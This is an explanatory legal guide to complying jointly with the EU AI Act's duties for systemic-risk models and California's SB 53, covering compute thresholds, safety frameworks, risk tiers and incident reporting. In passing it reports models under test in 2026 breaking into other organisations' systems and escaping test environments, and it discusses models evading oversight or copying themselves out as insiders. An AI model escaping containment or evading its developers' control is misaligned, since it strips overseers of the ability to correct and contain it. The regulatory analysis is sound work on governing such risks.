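# Complying with the EU AI Act and California's frontier AI law together: model testing, risk monitoring and incident reporting

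## The two laws and what kind of duty each imposes

The European Union and California each have a law for companies that build the most capable artificial intelligence (AI) models. The EU's AI Act, a 2024 regulation, covers many kinds of AI and deals with general-purpose models in Chapter V. California's law is the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act of 2025, or SB 53. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, among others, are subject to both. The laws overlap considerably, including on safety plans, risk assessments and incident reports, but how much of the work a company can do once for both depends on the kind of duty each imposes. The EU rules require a company to test its models and reduce their risks, while SB 53 requires it to publish how it deals with such risks and then follow what it published.

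### Basic terms

A general-purpose AI model can do many different tasks competently, and other companies can build it into their own products. For example, the model behind a chatbot may write software, translate a contract and answer questions about chemistry. Americans more often say "foundation model". *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025) treats the two terms as equivalent and uses "frontier model" for the most capable foundation models.

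Developers train such a model by adjusting its numerical parameters, called weights, using a very large body of data. Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations this takes. Both laws use it as a rough proxy for capability. The EU sets its threshold at 10^25 operations and California sets its at 10^26.

A model evaluation is a structured test of what a model can do or how it behaves. In red-teaming, called "adversarial testing" in the AI Act, testers act as attackers. For example, they might try to persuade the model to ignore its safeguards or to give instructions for a weapon, so that the developer can fix the weakness before a malicious user finds it.

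A safety framework is a company's standing document on how it assesses and limits severe risks. It typically names levels of dangerous capability and the protections a model needs when it reaches each one. According to the opening findings of the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), the major developers already wrote and published such frameworks voluntarily, but not all of them reported consistently enough to protect the public.

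### The European rules

The AI Act entered into force on 1 August 2024 and applies in stages. According to the European Commission, anyone placing a general-purpose model on the European market has had to meet the duties of Chapter V since 2 August 2025, but providers of models already on the market before that date have until 2 August 2027 to comply. Article 53 sets duties for all general-purpose models, mainly documentation and a copyright policy. Article 55 adds four more for models with systemic risk, in practice the most advanced ones.

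These duties applied for a year before the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises providers of general-purpose models, gained formal powers to enforce them on 2 August 2026. It can now demand documents, obtain access to a model to evaluate it, require corrective measures and impose fines. The law firm Wilson Sonsini notes that the office prefers to begin with informal "technical compliance dialogues" and may use its formal powers if the dialogues do not resolve its concerns.

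Six days earlier, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), the so-called AI Omnibus, had also taken effect. It postponed the Act's main rules for high-risk AI systems because the technical standards and national authorities on which those rules depend were late. The rules now apply from 2 December 2027 for systems in certain sensitive uses, such as biometric identification, and from 2 August 2028 for systems in regulated products such as medical devices. A system is high-risk because of the use or product it serves, so a powerful model is not high-risk merely because of its capabilities, which instead determine whether it carries systemic risk. Steptoe's *EU AI Act Amendments Enter Into Force*, another law firm's summary, states that the amendments neither suspend nor defer the obligations for general-purpose models. Within Chapter V, the Omnibus replaced one paragraph, Article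 56(6), on how the Commission assesses codes of practice.

### From SB 1047 to SB 53

Before its current frontier AI law, California's legislature passed a stricter bill in 2024, Senator Scott Wiener's SB 1047, which Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Gov. Gavin Newsom vetoes AI safety bill opposed by Silicon Valley* (2024), developers would have had to submit their safety plans to the state Attorney General and to be able to turn off the models under their direct control. The Attorney General could have held them liable if such a model caused harm or an imminent threat to public safety. The bill would also have created a state body called the Board of Frontier Models.

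Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047 on 29 September 2024. Newsom (2024), in *SB 1047 Veto Message*, objected above all that the bill selected models by size and cost. He argued that smaller, specialised models might be just as dangerous, so the bill could give the public "a false sense of security". He also objected that it did not distinguish risky uses from trivial ones. But he accepted that California should act before a catastrophe and might have to act alone if Congress did nothing, provided that the rules rested on evidence.

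That same month Newsom asked three scholars, Fei-Fei Li, Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar and Jennifer Tour Chayes, for a report on suitable rules. The final version, by Bommasani and colleagues, appeared on 17 June 2025 and does not endorse any particular bill. It borrows the idea of an "evidence dilemma" from an international scientific report. Early rules may prove useless because the evidence behind them is thin, but waiting for better evidence may leave society unprepared. Bommasani and colleagues therefore recommend policy that produces evidence, in which companies disclose their practices, outsiders check them, employees can report concerns without fear, and a public body collects reports of harm. They call this approach "trust but verify". One of the historical cases they draw on is the tobacco industry, where the suppression of independent research left consumers and states badly informed,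 though they are careful not to attribute the same motives to AI companies.

Wiener's second bill, SB 53, follows this approach. Newsom signed it on 29 September 2025, exactly a year after the veto, and it took effect on 1 January 2026. It selects developers by computing power and revenue, so Newsom's main complaint about SB 1047 seems to apply to it too. The legislature responded by having a state department review the definitions every year and by conceding that smaller companies' models may need further legislation. SB 53 leaves out the off switch, the new board and the liability for harm caused by a model.

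The statute repeats several of the report's principles almost word for word, with one omission. Bommasani and colleagues name three key instruments of transparency: whistleblower protections, third-party evaluations and public-facing information sharing. The legislature's finding keeps only the first and third, and SB 53 accordingly does not require any outside evaluation. A large developer must describe its approach to using third parties and disclose how far it involved them. In *Trust but Verify*, Singer, Bateman and colleagues (2026) describe the law as trusting companies to design their own risk practices while empowering government to verify what they claim. The text clearly supports the first part of that description but supports the second less well, since SB 53 gives no state body the power to test a model; the state receives reports, and the Attorney General can sue.

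### The duties side by side

Article 55 of the EU AI Act sets out four duties in one paragraph. Here are its operative words beside the main duties of SB 53.

| Subject | AI Act, Article 55(1) | SB 53 |
|---|---|---|
| Testing | (a) "perform model evaluation" using "standardised protocols and tools" that match the state of the art; the evaluation must include "conducting and documenting adversarial testing of the model" | Describe in the safety framework how the company assesses whether a model could pose a catastrophic risk; comply with the framework |
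| Reducing risk | (b) "assess and mitigate possible systemic risks at Union level", whether they stem from development, release or use | Describe in the framework how the company applies and reviews mitigations; comply with the framework |
| Incidents | (c) "keep track of, document, and report, without undue delay" relevant information about serious incidents and possible corrective measures | Report critical safety incidents to the Governor's Office of Emergency Services (Cal OES) |
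| Security | (d) "ensure an adequate level of cybersecurity protection" for the model and its physical infrastructure | Describe in the framework how the company secures unreleased model weights; comply with the framework |
| Publication | None | Publish the framework, and a transparency report with each new or substantially modified frontier model |
| Internal use | No separate duty | Send Cal OES summaries of any assessment of catastrophic risk from the company's own use of its models |
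| Honesty | None | Make no materially false or misleading statement about catastrophic risk or its management |
| Employees | None | Do not silence or punish covered staff who report dangers or violations |

Only large developers have the framework and internal-use duties. Every frontier developer must report incidents, be truthful, respect whistleblower protections and publish a shorter transparency report.

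The two laws also cover different harms. Under the EU Act, a systemic risk is one that is specific to the capabilities of the most advanced models and has a significant impact on the EU market, either through the model's reach or through its effects on matters such as health, security or fundamental rights. In California, a catastrophic risk means a risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in property damage, from one incident. The incident must also be one of three listed kinds: expert-level help with a weapon of mass destruction, a cyberattack or serious crime that the model commits without meaningful human oversight, or the model's escape from its developer's or user's control. Large-scale manipulation of public opinion, for example, could count as a systemic risk but is not on California's list.

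The two laws also differ in who can read the results. Article 55(3) of the EU AI Act requires the authorities to keep confidential whatever they obtain under that article. SB 53 requires the company to publish its framework and transparency report on its website, with redactions for trade secrets and security. It exempts only the incident reports, the internal-use summaries and the whistleblowers' reports from public records disclosure.

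### The article, the Code and the standard

Article 55 of the EU AI Act leaves nearly all practical questions open, including which evaluations to run, how often to run them, and how much risk is acceptable. Voluntary codes of practice fill in these details. Under Article 56, the AI Office encourages and facilitates the drafting of these codes, and under Article 55(2) a provider may rely on one to demonstrate compliance until a European harmonised standard is available.

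The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice came out on 10 July 2025. Thirteen independent experts led the drafting, over three rounds of consultation with more than 1,400 participants. It has three chapters, on transparency, copyright, and safety and security. Only the last, the European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter* (the Code, for short), concerns Article 55. The chapter assumes that about 5 to 15 providers would fall under the duties it addresses.

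The legal obligations come from the article; the Code, in the European Commission's words, "does not impose obligations". Following the Code also does not establish that a company complies. The recitals of the Omnibus state that codes of practice "do not grant a presumption of conformity". Companies get that presumption by following a harmonised standard, and the regulator then starts by assuming that they comply, as far as the standard covers the duty. The Omnibus also removed the Commission's power to approve a code by a formal implementing act. The Commission now publishes its assessment of whether a code is adequate, and it and the AI Board of member-state representatives had already found this one adequate.

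The benefit of signing is therefore practical. The European Commission has committed to focus its enforcement on whether signatories adhere to the Code, so they know fairly precisely what the regulator will look at. It also promised to be patient for the first year with signatories that had not yet implemented everything, but that period ended in August 2026. A company may withdraw its signature at any time.

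Kroet (2025) counted about 26 companies on the first list of signatories, on 1 August 2025. By September 2026, the European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) listed 21 full signatories, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI. Elon Musk's xAI signed only the safety chapter and, TechInformed reported, criticised the rest as "overreach". It must show by other means that it meets the transparency and copyright duties. No Chinese company was on the first list, and Meta refused to sign. Meta's chief global affairs officer, Joel Kaplan, complained of "legal uncertainties" and of measures going "far beyond the scope of the AI Act" in a statement carried by Euronews' *Meta rebuffs EU's AI Code of Practice* (2025).

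A company that refuses to sign the Code must still comply with Article 55. It must show what the article calls "alternative adequate means of compliance", which the European Commission assesses. The Commission expects the company to report its measures and explain how they satisfy the law, for instance through a gap analysis that compares them with the Code. The company may also face more requests for information and for access to its models than a signatory would. Kaplan's complaint therefore has some substance, because the Commission suggests the Code as a standard of comparison even for companies that are not bound by it. However, a company with good tests of its own can still argue that they are adequate, which it could not do if the Code were law.

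### What each law makes compulsory

A company that releases a new model without adversarial testing violates Article 55(1)(a) of the EU AI Act, whatever its safety framework contains and whether or not it signed the Code. Under California's SB 53, the omission is a violation if the company promised in its framework to do adversarial testing on each model, and the Attorney General can sue. If the company instead promised another form of assessment and carried it out, it has complied with SB 53.

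SB 53 in effect requires a large developer to do some assessment of catastrophic risks. The statute defines a framework as protocols to "manage, assess, and mitigate catastrophic risks", so a document without any assessment would hardly qualify, and a large developer's transparency report must summarise the assessments and their results. But the California Legislature prescribed no method, no minimum standard and no level of risk at which a company must hold a model back. It stated its intent as "to create more transparency", and said only that collective safety "will depend in part" on due care in development. One awkward consequence is that a company that promises more in its framework exposes itself to more violations.

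The recurring duties in SB 53 are mostly paperwork: a yearly review of the framework, summaries of internal-use assessments every three months unless the company sets another reasonable schedule, and a transparency report with each major release. None of these is a test, although a company may have to run tests to have something to report. Commentary on the law often makes the duty sound heavier. Brookings' *What is California's AI safety law?*, for example, says that developers must maintain a "continuous process for spotting and mitigating catastrophic risks".

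Article 55 sets no frequency for testing either, and neither it nor SB 53 uses the phrase "continuous red-teaming". The closest wording is in Measure 1.2 of the Code, under which signatories "continuously" assess and mitigate systemic risks throughout a model's life. This involves monitoring after release and lighter evaluations, some of them automated, at trigger points. Each signatory chooses and justifies those points in its own framework, and they might be dates, amounts of training compute or stages of development.

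## Working out which companies and models are covered

In the EU, a model that crosses the compute threshold is presumed to pose systemic risk. The company can contest this, and the Commission can also designate a model below the threshold. In California, the compute threshold alone decides whether a model is a frontier model, and the developer's revenue then determines how many duties apply.

### The European test

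Under guidelines the European Commission issued in 2025, a model normally counts as general-purpose if its training took more than 10^23 operations and it can produce text, speech, images or video. The figure is only indicative, so a model above it that does a single narrow task may not qualify, and a versatile model below it may.

When a model's training compute reaches 10^25 operations, the Act presumes that the model matches or exceeds the capabilities of the most advanced models and so carries systemic risk. Article 52 requires the provider to notify the Commission within two weeks of the day the model meets the threshold or the day it becomes known that it will. The second date usually comes first, because developers plan the size of a training run in advance. Orrick's *EU Commission* (2025), a law firm's summary of the guidelines, points out that a company may therefore have to notify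 before training is complete. The notification must give the estimated compute and the method of calculation, according to PPC Land's *Commission releases AI Act guidelines and Meta won't sign code of practice*. Signatories of the Code must also confirm their safety framework within four weeks of notifying.

A provider may argue in its notification that its model lacks the capabilities of the most advanced models, or poses no systemic risk for some other reason, but the burden of proof is on the provider. If the Commission accepts the argument, the extra duties end when the Commission informs the provider. If it refuses, the duties apply from the moment the model met the threshold, so a provider cannot safely put off its risk assessment while it waits for an answer.

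A model trained with fewer than 10^25 operations can still come under Article 55. The Commission may designate it as a systemic-risk model if its capabilities or impact equal those of the most advanced models. It can do so on its own initiative or after an alert from its scientific panel. The Commission's guidance on AI agents (systems that take actions as well as answer questions) lists autonomy and tool use as factors that can be decisive.

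The EU AI Act's duties fall on the provider that places the model on the EU market, which means making it available there for the first time. Downloads, cloud services, integration into an application and access through an API (an interface that lets other software call the model) all count. Use inside the company also counts if the model runs processes that are essential to a product or service for third parties or that affect the rights of people in the EU. The Commission's guidelines are not binding, since only the Court of Justice of the EU can interpret the Act authoritatively, but the Commission bases its enforcement on them.

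### The Californian test

SB 53 applies to frontier developers, meaning anyone who has trained, or begun to train, a foundation model with more than 10^26 operations. The definition includes intended compute, so a company becomes a frontier developer when it starts a training run that it plans to take past that threshold, and it does not have to notify anyone when this happens.

The total includes any later fine-tuning (further training on a smaller, more specific dataset), reinforcement learning (training by reward) or other material modification. Suppose the original run takes 9 × 10^25 operations, just under the threshold. Reinforcement learning that adds 2 × 10^25 brings the total to 1.1 × 10^26 and makes the model a frontier model.

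California's law classes a frontier developer as large if it and its affiliates (companies under common control) together had more than $500 million in gross revenue in the previous calendar year. A small developer therefore counts as large if its group's combined revenue is above that threshold. An earlier version of the bill set the threshold at $100 million, and legislators raised it to address opponents' concerns, according to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025).

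| Subject | Every frontier developer | Large frontier developers also |
|---|---|---|
| Safety framework | None | Write, publish and follow one, and review it every year |
| Transparency report | State the release date, languages, types of output, intended uses, restrictions and a means of contact | Summarise the risk assessments, their results and the part outside evaluators played |
| Internal use | None | Send Cal OES summaries of risk assessments |
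| Incidents | Report critical safety incidents | Nothing further |
| Honesty | Do not mislead about catastrophic risk or its management | Do not mislead about compliance with the framework |
| Employees | Do not silence or punish covered staff, and tell them their rights | Run a channel for anonymous reports |

The statute requires only large frontier developers to summarise their assessments of catastrophic risk, although Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53* implies that every frontier developer must do so. The clause on civil penalties also refers only to large developers.

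### Worked cases

A developer can estimate the compute of a planned training run with a rule of thumb:

compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

A token is a word or a piece of one. For each token, training takes about two operations per parameter to produce the model's prediction and about four more to work out how the parameters should change. Some models use only some of their parameters for each token, and only those count. The estimate covers one training run, so the developer must add the operations from any later training.

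Training a model with 200 billion parameters on 15 trillion tokens takes 6 × (2 × 10^11) × (1.5 × 10^13) = 1.8 × 10^25 operations, which is nearly twice the EU threshold but less than a fifth of California's. The run passes the EU threshold of 10^25 after about 8.3 trillion tokens, but the company already knew from its plan that it would, so the two-week notification period began earlier.

Training a model with 1 trillion parameters on 20 trillion tokens takes 6 × 10^12 × (2 × 10^13) = 1.2 × 10^26 operations, which exceeds the compute thresholds in both laws. How each law applies then depends on who owns the model and what happens to it.

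| Case | AI Act | SB 53 |
|---|---|---|
| 200 billion parameters, on sale in the EU and California | Systemic-risk model | Not a frontier model |
| 1 trillion parameters, on sale in both, revenue above $500 million | Systemic-risk model | All duties |
| The same, but revenue of $100 million | Systemic-risk model | Only the duties of every frontier developer |
| 1 trillion parameters, large developer, in-house use only | Depends on the use, and partly disputed | All duties except the transparency report |
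| Another company fine-tunes the trillion-parameter model on 100 billion tokens | That company is not a provider | That company is probably not a frontier developer |

Revenue does not affect coverage in the EU. The developer with $100 million in revenue has all four Article 55 duties, although the Code allows smaller companies to comply in simpler ways. California does not require the same developer to write a framework or risk summaries. If its revenue passed $500 million in 2027, it would become a large developer in January 2028.

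A model used only in-house does not need a transparency report under California's law, because the statute defines deployment as making a model available to a third party. Giving outside testers access does not count as deployment if the main purpose is to develop or evaluate the model. The developer's framework must still cover the model, and the duties on incidents and internal-use summaries also apply.

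In the EU, whether an in-house model is covered depends on what it does. If it handles customers' requests or screens job applicants, it probably counts as placed on the market under the Commission's account of that term. A model that only helps engineers build its successor is a harder case. In *Internal Deployment in the AI Act*, Pistillo (2025) says it is an open question whether the Act applies to in-house use, but argues that recital 97 could bring it in. Under that recital, a model counts as placed on the market once its provider builds it into its own AI system and puts the system into service, which arguably includes use by the provider's own staff. A model that works as a coding agent needs tools and access to files, so it is nearly always part of such a system. Pistillo adds that if these models were excluded, the Act could oddly cover weaker in-house systems but miss the most capable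 ones.

The main objection comes from the same recital, which exempts a provider's own model when the provider uses it for purely internal processes that are not essential to a product or service for others and do not affect people's rights. A developer could argue that research on its next model fits that description, and a regulator could reply that such research is essential to a company that sells models. Andrš (2026), in *You Don't Have to Sell It to Be Bound by It*, warns that companies cannot assume a model is out of scope just because it stays in-house, and that seems right under the current text.

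The EU rules are clearer for the company that fine-tunes someone else's model. Under the Commission's guidelines, a company that modifies another's model becomes a provider only if it uses more than a third of the original training compute. This company's extra training takes 6 × 10^12 × 10^11 = 6 × 10^23 operations, or 0.5% of the original. A third would be 4 × 10^25 operations, or about 6.7 trillion tokens. Even then, the company would have to document only its changes and the new training data.

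SB 53 has no rule for companies that modify another developer's model, and its definitions do not fit together well here. A frontier model's compute includes the original training run, which suggests that a fine-tuned frontier model is still a frontier model, whoever fine-tuned it. But a frontier developer is a person who "has used, or intends to use" that much computing power, so the more natural reading is that a company adding 0.5% to another developer's compute does not qualify.

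### Open weights, older models and foreign companies

An open-weight model is one whose weights anyone can download. The AI Act exempts some providers of free and open-source models from preparing technical documentation and, if they are based outside the EU, from appointing a representative there. These exemptions apply only if the licence allows free access, use, modification and distribution, and the weights and architecture are public. Providers of systemic-risk models must meet every duty, whatever the licence. SB 53 has no exemption for open weights. Publishing weights counts as deployment under the statute, which includes making a model available for "modification" or "copying".

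The EU gives companies until 2 August 2027 to comply for older models, based on when each model came onto the market, so a company may already have duties for one model but not yet for another. Updates complicate this. The guidelines, as PPC Land quotes them, date a model's lifecycle from "the start of the large pre-training run" and treat the provider's later work on the model as part of that lifecycle. A company might argue from this that an updated version of a 2024 model keeps the later deadline, but that is an inference.

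California's SB 53 has no general grace period for older models. A large developer's framework must cover all its frontier models, whatever their age, and the duty to report incidents also applies to older models. However, a frontier model that was already in use when the law took effect needs no transparency report until its developer substantially modifies it.

The AI Act applies to any provider that places a model on the EU market, wherever the provider is based. A provider outside the EU must first appoint a representative there. SB 53 barely addresses its own geographic reach. Its definition of a frontier developer covers any "person", without specifying whether the company must have an office in California, train its models there or have users there. This matters little for the best-known American developers because most of them operate in the state, and Brookings expects the law to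 work as a national standard for that reason. It is less clear how the law applies to a foreign laboratory that has no presence in California but whose model Californians can download. To enforce the law against such a laboratory, the Attorney General would first have to persuade a court that it had jurisdiction.

### Whether the AI Act covers testing before release

A company that has done these calculations and plans to sell its model in Europe knows that Article 55 will apply. Lawyers disagree about whether it applies while the company is still testing. The dispute became urgent in 2026, after models under test broke into other organisations' systems. Soares (2026), in *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough*, reports that legal experts question how far the EU's powers extend. Euronews' *EU's AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) raises the same doubt about models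 that escape their test environments. Constantin (2026), in *'AI must remain under human direction'*, reports that some lawyers go further and say the Act's research exemption places testing outside its scope.

Article 2(6) of the EU AI Act exempts models that a company develops and puts into service "for the sole purpose of scientific research and development". Article 2(8) exempts "any research, testing or development activity" on a model before it goes on the market or into service.

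Paragraph 6 will rarely help a commercial developer, because a model meant for sale has more than one purpose. Pistillo also notes that recital 25 separates scientific research from product-oriented research, though the Act defines neither. Pistillo distinguishes them by analogy with the EU's chemicals regulation, where scientific research means small-scale experiments under controlled conditions. On that analogy, a model that researchers train to misbehave so they can study the failure would be exempt, but work on training the next product more efficiently would not. Pistillo acknowledges that the analogy has limits. The Large Hadron Collider is large-scale scientific research, and EU data protection law counts privately funded technological development as scientific research.

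Paragraph 8 is a more serious obstacle because its exclusion for testing before a model is placed on the market plainly covers testing before release. The definition of a general-purpose model in Article 3(63) also leaves out models used for research, development or prototyping before release, and recital 97 says that providers' obligations apply once a model is on the market. On this reading, a company has no duty to test on any date before release, and the AI Office has no authority over how the company contains a model during a test.

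The main counter-argument is that Article 55 requires providers to assess and mitigate systemic risks, including those that stem from a model's "development". That word would add little if the Act ignored everything before release. Article 52 supports the same reading. According to the European Commission, providers must notify it when they know they are developing one of the most advanced models, which can be well before release. The Commission also considers that, when it rejects a provider's objections, the duties apply from when the model met the compute threshold, which normally happens during training.

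The Code's first recital more explicitly extends risk management to development "before and after a model has been placed on the market", and signatories commit to a full risk assessment before release. This shows how the drafters understood Article 55, but a voluntary code cannot widen the Act's scope.

The provisions can be reconciled. Recital 25 adds that, although earlier research is excluded, a system that results from it must comply once it goes on the market or into service. On this reading, Article 55 would require nothing on the day of a test, but a provider that released a model without having evaluated it, or without having assessed the risks from its development, would be in breach from the day of release. Testing would therefore be compulsory in practice for any model bound for the EU market, but a model that escaped from a test and never went on the market could fall outside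 the Act. This reading seems the most plausible, though only the Court of Justice can settle the matter.

The exemption may also end before a model is released. Paragraph 8 covers activity before a model is put into service, and Pistillo argues that this can include service inside the company. If so, a developer whose engineers already work with the model could no longer rely on the exemption. OpenAI had GPT-4 available internally for six months before the public did. The AI Office has sent developers requests for information on security, external evaluation and the monitoring of use, which suggests that it does not consider testing beyond its powers.

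SB 53 has no research exemption. Its definition of catastrophic risk covers a frontier model's "development, storage, use, or deployment", so a large developer's framework has to address risks that arise before release.

### Compute as a measure of risk

Compute measures the effort that went into a model and only indirectly what the model can do. Newsom made a similar complaint when he vetoed SB 1047, as did the chairs of the Code's safety chapter in a statement when the European Commission published the Code. They had assumed that about 5 to 15 providers would be covered, because the Act defines systemic risk in terms of capabilities at the frontier. The threshold of 10^25 may have suited that definition when only a handful of models exceeded it, but the chairs cited estimates that hundreds would exceed it within a few years. They asked the Commission to raise the threshold, to decide quickly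 when a provider contests the presumption, to explore thresholds based on capability, and to state that it will enforce the duties only for risks specific to the frontier.

California's higher threshold has the opposite weakness. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) observed that DeepSeek's latest models fell below it, even though tests by the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation had found them far easier to hijack and jailbreak than comparable models from OpenAI and Anthropic. Better training methods will widen this gap in coverage. Reason Foundation's *California's AI law works by staying narrow* reports that training efficiency has historically doubled about every 16 months. At that rate, matching the trillion-parameter model above would take 6 × 10^25 operations after 16 months, which is below SB 53's threshold, and 7.5 × 10^24 after 64 months, which is also below the threshold for the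 EU presumption. Both laws would still cover the older, less efficient model.

Fixed thresholds also encourage avoidance. Brookings reports fears that companies will stop training just short of 10^26 operations or arrange their business to keep revenue under $500 million. Counting affiliates' revenue makes it harder to stay under the revenue threshold, and counting later fine-tuning prevents a company from avoiding the compute threshold by splitting one long training process into two shorter ones.

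The best argument for a compute threshold is that a developer can calculate compute before training begins, but can measure capabilities only once there is a model to test. A capability threshold would leave a company unsure of its duties until late in development, and it might discourage thorough testing if a high score brought more regulation. In the EU, designation and the right to contest the presumption can also correct a poor result in individual cases, and the Act lets the Commission adjust the threshold without new legislation.

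California instead relies on a yearly review of its definitions by the state's Department of Technology, with the first recommendations due by 1 January 2027. The department must consider whether companies can tell in advance if the law will cover them, how simple the test is, and whether outsiders can verify the result. Orrick's *California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025) presents the review as a way to keep the law from covering more and more developers as computing gets cheaper. The review could also extend the law to efficient models that fall below the current threshold. But the department can only recommend changes, and making them requires a new statute. An earlier version of the bill let the Attorney General adjust the definition of a covered developer by regulation, but the legislature removed that power.

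## Writing a safety framework that meets both laws

A large frontier developer that sells a systemic-risk model in the EU will usually need a safety framework for each law. SB 53 requires one. Article 55 of the AI Act does not mention one, but the first commitment in the Code requires every signatory to write one. The two frameworks can share most of their text, but the Code requires more analysis, including a reasoned decision about how much risk is acceptable.

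### What the document must contain

SB 53 requires the company to describe how it "approaches" each of ten subjects. The European Commission's Code requires a high-level description of everything a signatory does to assess and limit systemic risk, plus several specific items.

| Subject | SB 53, section 22757.12(a) | The Code |
|---|---|---|
| Standards | How the company incorporates national and international standards and industry best practice | The framework itself must be state of the art |
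| Thresholds | Capability levels that could pose a catastrophic risk, and how the company assesses them | Measurable risk tiers, including at least one that the model has not reached |
| Acceptable risk | Nothing specific | Criteria for what is acceptable, a justification and a safety margin |
| Mitigations | How the company applies them after its assessments | What each tier will require |
| Decision to proceed | How the company reviews risks and mitigations before deployment or extensive internal use | No development, release or use unless the risks are acceptable |
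| Forecasts | None | Estimates of when a model will pass the highest tier reached so far |
| Outsiders | Use of third parties to assess risks and mitigations | How input from governments and others affects the decision to proceed |
| Security | Protection of unreleased weights | A goal that specifies which attackers the company must withstand |
| Incidents | How the company identifies and responds to critical safety incidents | How it tracks and reports serious incidents |
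| Governance | Internal practices to ensure that staff follow the framework | Defined responsibilities at every level of the company |
| Internal use | Risks from the company's own use, including a model that gets around oversight | No separate item, but the rules on use apply |
| Updates | What triggers an update, and which changes to a model call for a new transparency report | How the company updates and approves the framework |

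The largest difference concerns thresholds. Under SB 53, a threshold can be any description of a dangerous capability, and a company may set one tier or several. The Code requires measurable tiers, and at least one must be above the model's present level, so that the company decides what to do before a model reaches it. A signatory may use other criteria where tiers are unsuitable, except for the four risks the Code lists.

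Suppose a company defines two capability tiers for cyberattacks. A first-tier model can exploit known flaws in ordinary software, while a second-tier model can find new flaws in well-defended systems and exploit them without help. The company tests for the second tier with 100 tasks and sets the threshold at 50 successes. Its newest model succeeds on 42. Under SB 53, the company could publish the threshold, report that the model fell below it, and release the model with first-tier safeguards.

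The Code also requires a safety margin, because testers may not have drawn out everything the model can do, the model may improve later, and attackers may get around the safeguards. If the company judges that these uncertainties call for a margin of 10 successes, it must treat the score of 42 as 52, which puts the model in the second tier. The company must then have the second-tier safeguards in place before release. It must also estimate, as a range of dates or a probability distribution, when it will have a model beyond the highest tier that any of its models has reached, and state its assumptions.

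The Code then requires the signatory to act on the assessment. If the risks are not acceptable, or soon will not be, the signatory must take measures such as withholding, restricting or recalling the model, and must also add safeguards and repeat the assessment. SB 53 only requires the company to describe how it reviews its assessments when it decides to deploy. The European rule is less strict than it looks, because the company defines acceptable risk itself. But the company must justify its definition, and the AI Office can challenge that justification.

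The Code is also more specific about who does what, and describes an arrangement that is presumed to be sufficient. A board committee oversees risk management. The executives who run research or products are responsible for the risks their work creates. Another executive, such as a chief risk officer, monitors those risks and must not also run research or products. An internal auditor or similar person tells the board whether the risk management works. Management must also make sure these people have enough staff, money, information and computing power. The same arrangement would satisfy SB 53, which requires only "internal governance practices".

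A signatory to the Code must plan its security against insiders and outside groups with no state backing. The Code describes such a group as about ten experienced professionals who spend several months and up to €1 million on one operation. Insiders include AI models that might try to copy themselves out of the company. SB 53 also covers internal and external parties but does not specify how capable an attacker the company should expect. It also lacks the Code's exemption for models less capable than one whose weights anyone can already download.

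A company can therefore write the European framework first and add what California requires. The main additions are the standards the company follows, how it decides when a modified model needs a new transparency report, and a separate treatment of internal use. *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025), from the AI evaluation nonprofit METR, is a template that anyone may copy. It draws mainly on the Code but warns that it may not fully adhere to it, so it is only a starting point.

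A signatory must meet the four-week deadline after notification and also approve its framework at least two weeks before the model goes on the market. SB 53 sets no such lead time, and a large company must have a framework as soon as it becomes a frontier developer.

### Which risks to cover

The Code requires every signatory to assess four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear attacks or accidents; loss of control; cyber offence; and harmful manipulation. The first three only loosely resemble the three kinds of incident in SB 53.

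| Risk | SB 53 | The Code |
|---|---|---|
| Weapons | Expert-level help in creating or releasing one | Significantly easier access to such weapons, or significantly greater impact, accidents included |
| Cyberattacks | Attacks by the model with no meaningful human oversight | Large-scale, sophisticated attacks that the model enables, whoever directs them |
| Loss of control | The model evades its developer or user | People can no longer reliably direct, modify or shut down the model |
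| Other serious crimes | Unsupervised conduct that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it | No separate item |
| Manipulation | Not covered | Strategic distortion of the beliefs or behaviour of large populations or important decision-makers |
| Minimum harm | More than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in property damage, from one incident | No fixed number |

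The difference on cyberattacks matters most in practice. Suppose a criminal gang directs a model step by step through an attack on a power company and causes $2 billion in damage. This is a central example of cyber offence under the Code, but it probably falls outside SB 53's clause on cyberattacks because people supervised the model throughout. A company writing a framework only for California could therefore concentrate on autonomous attacks and include little about models helping human hackers.

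California's definition also excludes information that people could find in substantially similar form somewhere other than a foundation model, lawful activity of the federal government, and harm from the model combined with other software if the model did not materially contribute to the harm. A fall in the value of shares does not count as property damage, so investors' losses in a stock market crash caused by a model would not count toward the $1 billion threshold.

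The Code also requires signatories to look for risks beyond the four. A signatory starts from five broad types: risks to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights and society as a whole. It has to draw on examples that include major accidents, loss of privacy, concentration of power and child sexual abuse material. It then keeps only the risks that meet the Act's definition of systemic risk and could spread at scale, and writes scenarios of how each harm might happen. SB 53 requires no comparable search because its list of risks is closed.

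The simplest approach is to use the European list throughout and mark which parts also concern catastrophic risk as California defines it. The marking could matter if a company publishes one document for both laws and then breaks a promise about manipulation. The Attorney General could argue that SB 53 requires compliance with the whole document. The company could reply that the statute defines a framework as protocols for catastrophic risks, so the rest of the document is not part of it. The statute's text supports either argument, but clear marking would strengthen the company's.

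### Keeping the framework up to date

California requires a large developer to review its framework every year and update it "as appropriate". If the developer makes a material change, it must publish the new version and a justification for the change within 30 days.

The Code also requires a signatory to assess its framework every year, counting from when a model goes on the market, and sooner if it has reason to think that the framework is no longer adequate or that it is no longer complying with it. A serious incident, a near miss, a new way of developing models or a weakened safeguard could each be a reason. The assessment must consider whether the framework will suit the models the company expects to have over the next 12 months. Each update needs a version number and a log of what changed and why, and the company must give the AI Office access to the unredacted text within five business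 days of approval.

For example, a company that approves a materially changed framework on Monday, 1 March 2027 must give the AI Office access by 8 March and publish the Californian version by 31 March. It can take most of the public justification for the change from its log for the AI Office. California requires publication of the framework itself, whereas a signatory has to publish only a summary of the European version, and only as far as this is necessary to assess or mitigate systemic risks.

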